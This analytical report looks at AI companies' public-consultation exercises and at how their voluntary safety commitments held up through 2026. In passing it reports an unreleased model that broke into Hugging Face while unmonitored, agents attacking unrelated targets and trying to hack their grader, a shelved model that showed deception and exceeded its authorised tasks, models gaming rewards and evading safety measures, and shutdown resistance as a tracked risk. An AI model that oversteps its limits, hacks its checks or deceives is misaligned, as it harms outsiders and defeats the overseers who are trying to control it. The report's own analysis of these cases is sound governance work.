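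If 65% of people who heard of no commitments supported a law, the researchers would need about 1,470 respondents per report, or about 7,350 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60%. Comparing the second report with the fourth would show how much one holdout matters, and comparing it with the fifth would measure the backlash. If the promises lowered support for government approval but raised support for compulsory publication, companies could use such promises to get a mild law instead of a strict one.

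## What happened when AI companies asked the public

A company can share some of its power instead of promising to use it well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have asked the public how their AI should behave, and said they wanted it to reflect more than their own staff's views. How much power they shared depends on which decisions they opened to the public, who took part and whether the company had to follow the result.

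### Six levels of public power

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Democracy Levels, a scale of how much of a decision an organisation has handed to a democratic process, such as an election or a citizens' assembly. The scale is inspired by the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. The paper's example is a company's rules on whether its AI may try to persuade people.

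| Level | What the public does | What happens to the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company writes them alone |
| 1 | Informs | The public makes recommendations, which the company interprets as it likes |
| 2 | Specifies | The public writes usable rules, which apply unless the company amends or vetoes them by a method fixed in advance |
| 3 | Binds | The company must apply the public's rules if they are feasible |
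| 4 | Initiates | A binding process starts automatically when a set condition is met |
| 5 | Governs | Public bodies also decide when and how such processes take place |

A process can reach a high level without being democratic, because the people with the power may not represent anyone. Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 on individual posts, where its decisions bind the company, but it was not designed to represent the public. On general policy it only advises, which is level 1, so Zuckerberg could rewrite the rules on speech without consulting it. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess separately whether participants resemble the population, know enough and have time to deliberate. They warn against binding an organisation to the results of a poor process.

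They also think the moral case for sharing power is strongest when a decision affects outsiders who cannot easily avoid the effects, and the effects are large enough to justify consulting them. One of their examples is the safety threshold a model must meet before release. Companies have mostly consulted the public about how chatbots talk, which is less urgent by this test.

### Anthropic's public constitution

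In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. A survey company recruited participants to match the population on age, gender, income and region, but could not match it on race (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it, because pilot studies without this filter had attracted more spam. The participants were therefore probably more interested in AI than most Americans.

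The researchers used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they considered irrelevant or offensive, 275 remained.

Three of the statements that made it into the final constitution were about disability. They asked for AI that was accessible to people with disabilities, adaptable and flexible for them, and understanding of them. To get in, each statement needed support from both of the groups into which Polis had sorted the voters by their voting patterns. Its score was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other:

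score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

The cut-off was about 0.723. The researchers picked it so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

This rule is stricter than a majority vote. Group B was a little over half the size of group A. If 95% of group A and 70% of group B agreed with a statement, about 86% of all voters would support it, but its score would be only 0.665 (0.95 × 0.70), so it would fail. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority", which understates this protection for group B. But a minority too small or scattered to form its own group would not get this protection.

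The researchers merged the three disability statements into an instruction to choose the response "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". They then trained two research models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The two models performed about equally well in language and mathematics.

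The disability principle reached a product in March 2024. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* explains that the company added it to Claude's constitution but left most of the other principles as published in May 2023. It was the only one of the public constitution's 75 principles that Anthropic said it had adopted. That count slightly understates the public's influence, because about half of the ideas in the two constitutions already overlapped. But the public put more emphasis than Anthropic on balanced information that reflects all sides, and Anthropic did not announce any change on that.

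Other statements failed at different stages. The researchers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution could not give the chatbot a way to do this. A proposal that AI should be an ordained minister got too little support. The two groups disagreed about a statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, so both failed.

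Filtering out divisive statements stops one group from imposing its values on another, but it leaves the hardest choices to someone else. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model. They see the high agreement as a sign that the public has common ground on AI, but many of the statements were hard to oppose. The final list includes, for example, instructions to choose the most "worthwhile" and the most "acceptable" response.

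Participants also could not see how their rules would affect the model. One principle was to choose the response that was "least scary". When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's constitution refused, while the other model wrote one. People who voted against scary AI were probably thinking of menacing machines rather than requests for scary fiction.

In the instructions to participants, the researchers said they would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". They did this for the research model, but a participant could reasonably have expected the rules to apply to the chatbot that customers use. Ovadya and colleagues rate the exercise as arguably level 1. It could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would accept or reject the results, and level 3 if it had committed to adopting them.

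Anthropic has since moved away from the method. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution that its own staff wrote. Abiri points out that the new text does not mention the 2023 experiment. He finds this frustrating, because the company already knew that public input was possible and would lead to different results.

Anthropic still asks people about AI through its opinion survey and interviews. An AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users how they used AI and what they hoped for and feared from it. Anthropic presents the results, published in March 2026, on its *Societal Impacts* page, where it says it uses such research to change Claude's behaviour. But the participants were users who had accepted an invitation, and they described their own lives and wishes rather than proposing or voting on rules, so the interviews count as level 1 at most.

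### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

OpenAI began in 2023 with Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme that funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of collecting public views on AI. The teams' work was advisory, and OpenAI still made every decision. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford who advised the programme, complains in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that it "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support".

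By February 2025, OpenAI was running its own pilot studies with around 1,000 people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. That August, it announced changes to the Model Spec based on public input. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All participants had to be able to read English.

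Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four responses to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

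The 80% figure is weak evidence that the public approves of the Model Spec. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the responses, and participants never read the document. The company admits that it had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so the model's rankings might match people's partly because of that training rather than because of the Model Spec. If the figure counts pairs of responses, as OpenAI's list of limitations suggests, a random ranking would score about 50%.

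Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. They considered dangers that can't be seen in a single conversation, such as the large-scale political manipulation that looser rules might allow. This was sensible, but OpenAI could have explained these dangers to the participants and asked them again. OpenAI also says it is less likely to accept changes to the highest-ranking rules in the Model Spec, so the public has the least influence over the rules that override all the others.

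Anthropic had asked people for rules without showing them the resulting behaviour, while OpenAI showed them behaviour and worked out the rules itself. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with participants and may have misunderstood what they wanted. Huang and colleagues do not describe checking the public constitution with participants either.

In 2026 OpenAI still supports public input. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in public feedback "to help keep humanity in control" of how people use and shape AI. But the company can reject this feedback, so it is only level 1 and falls well short of Altman's April commitment that labs alone should not make key decisions about AI.

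### Meta's community forums

Meta gives participants more time to learn and talk. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and polling firms recruit a sample meant to represent each country. People who need childcare or internet access get help. Participants study briefing materials, talk in groups of eight to ten on a platform with an AI moderator, question experts, and complete surveys before and after the forum. Meta lists three forums on AI.

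| Date | Participants | Countries | Main questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | What principles should guide how generative AI engages with users? |
| October 2024 | 887 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | How should AI agents personalise their services and interact with users? |
| November 2025 | 503 | India, United States | How should people use AI agents, and where do they see most value in them? |

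The first two forums covered topics such as how open chatbots should be with users, cultural sensitivities and how long companies should keep data. Broxmeyer (2024) explained in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that Meta was publishing the 2023 results so that other companies, researchers and governments could benefit too.

Meta says the forums "inform" its products and policies. Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom work for Meta, rate the AI forums as level 1. Meta's main example of a result is "mute assist", a tool that uses automatic speech detection in its virtual worlds. It came from a 2022 forum on bullying and harassment in virtual reality, with nearly 6,500 participants from 32 countries. Meta gives no comparable example from the AI forums in its account, last updated in March 2026. A Meta official told Democracy Technologies that "the commitment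 is very real", but the company has not promised to adopt any particular result.

### Whether people accepted the decisions more

Nobody seems to have measured whether these exercises made participants or outsiders more willing to accept the companies' decisions. Huang and colleagues leave the effects on participants to later research. OpenAI describes greater legitimacy as a key goal, but it measured whether people's preferences among responses matched its Model Spec, and people can agree with every rule in that document and still object to OpenAI writing it.

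Meta's surveys come closest to showing whether consultation makes people more willing to let a company decide about AI, because they record opinions before and after discussion. Before the 2023 forum, 49.8% of the 393 American participants thought AI had a positive impact, and afterwards more than half did, according to *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*. But this was an opinion about the technology, and someone could leave the forum more enthusiastic about chatbots without being any happier that Meta decides how they work. Meta could test this by asking participants before and after a forum whether it has the right to make these decisions, and asking similar people who did not attend the same question.

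Even a large effect on participants would barely change public opinion, because Anthropic's 1,002 participants were about one in every 260,000 American adults. The exercise could make the company's decisions more legitimate to the public only if many other people heard about it and were impressed. It could also do harm. Theiss-Morse's experiment suggests that people resent a selfish decision more when they have had their say first, and a participant who discovers that Anthropic adopted one principle out of 75 might feel that resentment.

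### The comparison with market research

The Odyssean Institute, which promotes a deliberative process of its own, wrote that OpenAI's grants looked like "market research masquerading as a public good". In its view, OpenAI asked how AI could improve democracy when it should have asked how to develop AI democratically. It also criticised Anthropic's experiment because the public could influence only one part of the training and had to accept everything else about the system. Frazier warns of "participation washing", in which companies consult people only for show.

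Some of the questions sound commercial. A company planning to sell AI agents would want to know where people see most value in them even if it had no interest in democracy. None of the exercises asked whether the company should release a dangerous model or how much risk was acceptable. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their work could do harm if it distracted from public input into how companies are run.

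A company can use the same methods for market research and for democracy, but the two differ in what it must do when it dislikes the answer. At level 1 it can do whatever it likes, so the critics are right about the companies' power. They are less persuasive about motives, since a company that wanted only flattering results would be unlikely to publish the rival constitution or a list of its method's weaknesses.

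Defenders reply that advice is a first step. Even the Odyssean Institute accepts this about OpenAI's grants. Ovadya and colleagues argue that companies and the public need practice, and that taking on too much at once can backfire. Facebook (now Meta) once put some of its policies to a vote of its users, and Frazier writes that the attempt failed because of low turnout. If Anthropic had bound itself to the public constitution in 2023, its chatbot would have refused to tell customers scary stories.

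If asking for advice were a first step, however, the companies should have taken a second by now. OpenAI has made some progress, from funding prototypes to changing the Model Spec. Anthropic put one principle from the public into a product, then wrote its next constitution without a comparable exercise. Each of Meta's AI forums has been smaller than the one before. No company has reached level 2 on its AI's values. To do so, a company would only have to ask the public for usable rules and announce in advance the reasons for which it might reject them. OpenAI could still have refused to loosen its rules on political persuasion, but it would have had to show that its reason was one it had announced.

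### Proposals for stronger forms

Frazier's council of 100 randomly chosen Americans, which he calls the People's AI Constitution Council, would get its power from federal contracts. Its members would serve two years, after three months of training. They would choose from constitutions written by AI labs, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would test how models trained on each constitution behave, and could recall the council if AI advanced so far that a constitution no longer worked. Because a new council would review the choice every two years, the plan resembles level 4 for any company that wants to sell to the government.

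Choosing three constitutions instead of one partly answers the worry that a majority would impose its values on everyone. But the council would choose from texts written by others, and labs have far more resources for writing them than a group collecting signatures. Experts from government and industry would also prepare the materials that teach council members about AI, even though the council is supposed to limit the power of both. Frazier expects few labs to give up federal contracts, but Anthropic risked a $200 million contract over two restrictions on military use. People outside the United States would have no say, although they use the same models.

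Landemore wants a global deliberation, starting on the companies' own platforms because no government or international body can reach so many people at once. In the first stage, chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would then draft a statement within months, showing where regions disagreed. In the second stage, people would discuss the draft online. Finally, citizens' assemblies around the world, with referendums where possible, would lead to a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the draft. The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments can ignore, though doing so damages their reputations.

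She concedes that chatbot users do not represent humanity, that the models summarising their views have values of their own, and that outsiders could not easily see how millions of answers became one text. She cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that leading models often held more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries it compared. She suggests that having several models debate the draft would leave a record of their disagreements, but a few companies would still control the models. For example, a model built by OpenAI might have to summarise complaints about OpenAI.

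Landemore answers the objection about representation by noting that early democratic constitutions excluded women until later generations corrected them. This comparison supports the proposal only if its later stages take place. Those states had legislatures that could amend their constitutions, whereas a company could publish the quick first draft, call it the voice of humanity and never pay for the assemblies. Landemore wants governments to fund the assemblies and the United Nations to convene the last one, which would reduce this danger if they agreed.

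Both plans are mainly about the principles AI should follow. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* proposes changes inside the companies that could also affect model releases. A rotating council of experts and ordinary people could give advice or make binding decisions on a company's most divisive questions, and could hold a seat on its board. Separate juries of specialists could judge when a model's effects on society had become unacceptable. *Shared Code* acknowledges that representing the public well is difficult and that investors may resist unusual structures.

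A board seat would give the public a vote where companies discuss their most serious risks, but probably only one. On a board the size of Anthropic's, the other six directors could always outvote the public's representative. A council with binding power over releases would avoid that problem, but under the present rules a company would have to agree to create it. At Anthropic, the people who now make release decisions would have to agree to give up that power.

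## How well voluntary safety commitments have lasted

A company that won't give the public a vote can still promise to behave well, and AI companies have made many such promises since 2023. These promises are easy to announce, but they are tested when keeping them would mean losing sales, investment or a lead over rivals. By the end of 2026, several had been tested in this way.

| Promise | What changed later | Reason the company gave | Could outsiders have stopped it? |
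|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015: work as a non-profit, free of the need to make money | By October 2025 it was a for-profit business under a foundation that owns 26% | It needed much more capital | Partly, through two state attorneys general |
| Sixteen companies, 2023–24: eight commitments to the White House | Nobody withdrew, but public evidence of compliance is patchy | None needed | No |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind | Dropped in February 2026 | Unclear thresholds, weak regulation, and steps too hard to take alone | No |
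| OpenAI, 2023: release nothing above "medium" risk | From April 2025, "high" risk allowed with safeguards, and looser rules if a rival goes first | Safety depends increasingly on real-world safeguards | No |
| OpenAI, 2023: test how persuasive its models are | Dropped in April 2025 | Usage rules and monitoring would cover the risk | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2024: test for listed dangerous abilities | More risks and tighter security added in 2025 and 2026 | New threats | No |

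### Promises made to governments

Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have internal and external testers attack their models to find weaknesses, to share information about dangers, and to protect model weights from theft.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on the three indicators for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

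A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. For example, companies have strong commercial reasons to stop rivals from stealing their models, and good reason to keep their security measures private. The researchers also note that some signatories barely develop models of their own. The scores do show that outsiders cannot tell whether companies kept most of these commitments, because nobody set up a way to check.

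The first seven companies' commitments were also narrower than they seemed. They covered only models more powerful than any already released, so they did not apply to a new model that merely matched GPT-4. However, the commitments outlasted the Biden administration, which had asked for them. Biden's successor rescinded his executive order on AI, which had some legal force, but the voluntary commitments were never undone.

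At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further by signing the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, announced by the British and South Korean governments. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. It would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, keeps a list of such frameworks. An edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compiled after the deadline lists twelve frameworks, so at least four of the original signatories had missed the deadline.

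### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original framework tied each level of dangerous ability to a matching set of safeguards. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that the framework "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind. Anthropic never had to pause, but in May 2025 it kept its commitment in a doubtful case, adopting stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons while unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold. By its own account, the burden was reasonable.

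Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons. First, tests could no longer establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not call the risk low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the safeguards for the next levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic's example is a standard for protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report called "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

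The last reason is the strongest, but it supports keeping the pause as much as removing it. A rule to stop if a company can't make its AI safe is meant for exactly that situation. The rule was hard to keep because others wouldn't stop. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. This is good evidence that competition played a part, though a company would rather blame its rivals than its investors, and the two pressures are hard to separate when investors are paying it to keep up.

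Anthropic reasonably argues that it could have met its old promise by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have betrayed the policy's purpose. It published the change, gave reasons, and must now publish a risk report every three to six months. But it says its new safety goals are not "hard commitments". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word, and now expect it to make some effort but nothing that would interfere much with its business. The revision may also conflict with the Seoul promise, but this is hard to judge because each signatory sets its own thresholds.

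The same week, Anthropic was risking its Pentagon contract to keep its limits on military use. A possible explanation for the difference is that refusing a customer loses a company only that contract, even if a rival accepts it, whereas a company that pauses loses more the longer its rivals keep going, and could lose its place at the frontier. If this is right, promises to refuse a use should last longer than promises to slow down.

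### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In December 2023, OpenAI said it would release no model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company became willing to release "high risk" models with suitable precautions, and to consider releasing a "critical" one if a rival already had. The first change was smaller than it sounds, since the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards. The second was more important, although *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches conditions to it, which OpenAI alone judges. The company must confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

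This clause reflects competition between labs, and it makes one company's promise depend on its least careful competitor. If every lab had such a clause, a single reckless release could lead all of them to loosen their rules.

In the same revision, OpenAI stopped testing specifically for persuasion. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the company's recent models had already reached "medium" on this risk. Under the old rules, the next level, "high", would have blocked a release. The timing looks bad, although nothing shows that OpenAI dropped the tests to avoid that outcome. In place of the tests before release, OpenAI said it would restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and watch for violations after release.

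Five months later Google DeepMind did the reverse, so competition can't explain everything. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) describes how the company added a category for "harmful manipulation" by models persuasive enough to change users' beliefs, and addressed the risk that models might resist being switched off. The April 2026 version went further. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it starts tracking some risks before they become critical and adds defences against insiders. Google is no less exposed to competition than OpenAI, but it may find such promises easier to keep, or they may not yet have required it to give anything up.

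OpenAI tightened its safety rules in the summer of 2026, after an unreleased model it was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that nobody was monitoring the model because OpenAI had underestimated it. The company paused about two weeks of training, put its largest run on hold and made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing. With a fixed supply of chips, that allows about 83% as much training (1 ÷ 1.2).

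The breach also showed that a company can keep every promise about releases and still put outsiders at risk. OpenAI used its framework to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release, and the model involved had never been released. By late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* was arguing that companies should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that rewards a model for success.

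An incident, rather than a law, led to these changes. Government pressure is easier to see in the governance framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the new Californian and European rules. Once the law requires part of a voluntary commitment, a company can no longer drop that part by issuing a new version.

### Refusals that cost money

The record also includes decisions to forgo sales. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Giving up a finished product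 amid fierce competition was a real sacrifice, but the loss was limited because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold the model, since one that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one.

Anthropic's decision in April to restrict Claude Mythos Preview is a purer case, because the model's hacking ability was a selling point and the people most at risk from a general release were not customers. No outsider is known to have forced the decision. The sacrifice was again temporary, because Anthropic put a model of the same class, Fable 5, on general sale in June. Anthropic later promised to let federal authorities test its models, but only after the government's order against Fable 5, so that promise was mostly due to government pressure.

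Altman also said he was keeping OpenAI off the stock market in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Companies delay listings for many reasons, and it is hard to check whether safety was OpenAI's.

These refusals show that companies will sometimes lose money for safety. But in each case the same executives could have decided otherwise, so the refusals are not evidence that a promise constrained them.

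### Whether a founding promise can bind a company

OpenAI's oldest promise was about its structure. It started in 2015 as a non-profit and said it would work for humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It added a profit-making arm in 2019, and in December 2024 it proposed a structure in which the non-profit would no longer control the business.

Investors were pushing OpenAI to restructure. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, disclosed in 2025 that it could cut its planned $40 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. Officials pushed against this, and in May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the non-profit's control, saying it had done so after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. In October it completed a compromise in which the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation,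 kept the power to appoint the directors.

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI, tried to enforce its founding promise in court. A jury rejected his $150 billion lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Juries can reject such a claim for reasons specific to the plaintiff, such as what he was told, what he agreed to at the time or how long he waited, so the verdict does not establish that founding promises mean nothing. Musk also ran a competing AI company, which gave him a conflict of interest as a defender of OpenAI's mission.

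The attorneys general achieved more than Musk did because American law lets state officials supervise charitable assets on the public's behalf. OpenAI's founders had made their promise by setting up a charity, so officials outside the company had standing to object when the founders wanted to change it. The non-profit kept formal control, but the change still weakened the promise considerably, because OpenAI is no longer free from the need to make money.

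No safety framework has a comparable guardian. Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust come closest, but both are part of the company's structure. A user or hospital harmed by the February revision would have had no one to appeal to for its reversal.

### Staff who object

Employees often know before anyone else that a promise is failing, and a lab can't easily replace its best researchers. In July 2026, 1,386 people working at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI research by AI could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control the results. They wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so instead of asking their employers to stop, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone at once.

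Two months later Amodei borrowed their phrase for the title of an essay. This is the best evidence that the staff had some influence, but it isn't proof, because he gives other reasons for writing the essay.

Some staff have resigned from AI labs, which makes problems public but also removes the people most likely to object the next time. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October. Digital Market Reports, in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, quotes him calling the company's culture "broken"; OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. That month Yoshua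 Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs.

In November the worry spread to unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Those with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Two dozen anonymous sources can't show what thousands of employees think, and worried people have more reason to call a journalist. But neither company disputed the basic problem in its reply. OpenAI pointed to new requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that keeping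 a model internal doesn't make it safe.

Some AI industry insiders want the companies to reserve future frontier models for their own use. This would keep dangerous tools from criminals, but it would also leave the most capable systems under the control of the few executives who run those companies, and outsiders would have less to inspect.

Staff pressure doesn't always favour caution. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees forced the board to take Altman back. Employees' shares, careers and loyalty to colleagues also influence them. No public evidence shows that staff objections caused a company to withhold a particular model, though Jain's alignment tests were presumably done by employees who had the authority to fail one.

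### Limits that depend on everyone

If competition leads companies to break their safety commitments, they might keep them better by making them together. On September 12, Amodei proposed a way to do this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), with three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with access like an employee's, then common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, then agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that the second would need government support because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Competition law generally disfavors agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

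Within nine hours Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all endorsed the idea in some form. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Neither company fully met that test. OpenAI shelved a model but released another within two months, and the companies had not agreed on a common limit by early December. Martin had warned in September, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

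Outside evaluation has made more progress. METR had unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely and say where Anthropic had removed material, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it might help other developers go faster. Anthropic may well be right about that, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement because METR doesn't sell the models, though Anthropic still decided what the public could read.

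On November 30 Altman and Brockman proposed two principles for OpenAI. There should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on technology and education, thought the proposal was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point about the word "evolving", because a limit that moves whenever the companies judge their safeguards good enough resembles the safety frameworks they have already rewritten.

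OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that each lab commit not to go below an agreed perplexity until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Perplexity is a numerical measure of how well a model predicts text, and a lower value means better prediction. During its first stage of training, a model assigns a probability *p* to each word or word fragment that comes next. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that typically gives the right fragment a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8. At one in seven, the loss is about 1.95 and the perplexity is 7.

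Anthropic responded on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss figures, offered to collaborate, and named three drawbacks of using loss as the measure. It misses much of what makes models capable, it is easy to game, and it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards. Loss doesn't measure that stage, so a lab could stop at the agreed limit and then use reinforcement learning to make its model far better at hacking.

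The third drawback is serious because a limit on perplexity alone could steer companies towards reinforcement learning, which is more dangerous and is one of the methods that most worry the labs' own staff. Mills reports that more capable models get better at gaming their rewards, including by getting round safety measures.

Even with perfect measurement, all companies are less likely to keep a promise when more of them have made it. Suppose that five companies each have a 90% chance of keeping a promise for a year, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that all five keep it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. In reality the decisions aren't independent, because one company's defection gives the others a reason to follow, as OpenAI's framework already states. An enforceable rule would help mainly by letting each company believe that the others will comply. Even an American law would not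 provide that assurance about rivals in China, and Amodei concedes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead.

### Whether public opinion had any effect

Berkowitz links the industry's change of position in September to public opinion. He writes that data centres were unpopular, people were panicking about doom, and legislators had realised, 51 days before the midterm elections, that cracking down could win votes. He suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules. This is a journalist's plausible interpretation, not evidence of what the executives were thinking. In his essay, Amodei gives two other causes. AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of agents might do.

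The timing suggests that public opinion had little direct effect on these changes. RAND's survey, which found that most Americans thought oversight of very capable AI was important, was under way in the same weeks that OpenAI loosened its framework. The tightening came in the late summer of 2026, but Americans' general view of AI had barely changed since March in Quinnipiac's polls, so public opinion can't easily explain the sudden change. It could still have mattered indirectly, if incidents made politicians pay attention to worries that voters already had. Showing that would require evidence from inside a company that executives changed a decision because they feared voters, and none has come out.

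### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

Chemical companies faced a similar situation in the 1980s. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical firms soon started a programme called Responsible Care, and in 1988 the main American trade association made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accidents and relations with nearby communities. For years the programme had no outside certification and no real penalty for ignoring the codes.

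King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme cut their toxic emissions no faster than other chemical companies, and if anything more slowly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, estimated that between 1988 and 2001 membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. One likely reason is that a company could benefit from the programme's reputation whether or not it kept its commitments.

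However, in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of accidents by roughly two-thirds. An explosion can destroy a company's plant and kill its workers, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. Companies in the programme seem to have kept the promises that protected themselves and neglected those that mainly protected other people.

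If AI companies behave the same way, they should be most likely to keep promises about problems that drive customers away, such as deceptive models, and least likely to keep promises about problems such as a release that helps someone attack a hospital. GPT-6.1 Astra fits this pattern and Mythos Preview does not, but two cases are far too few to test it.

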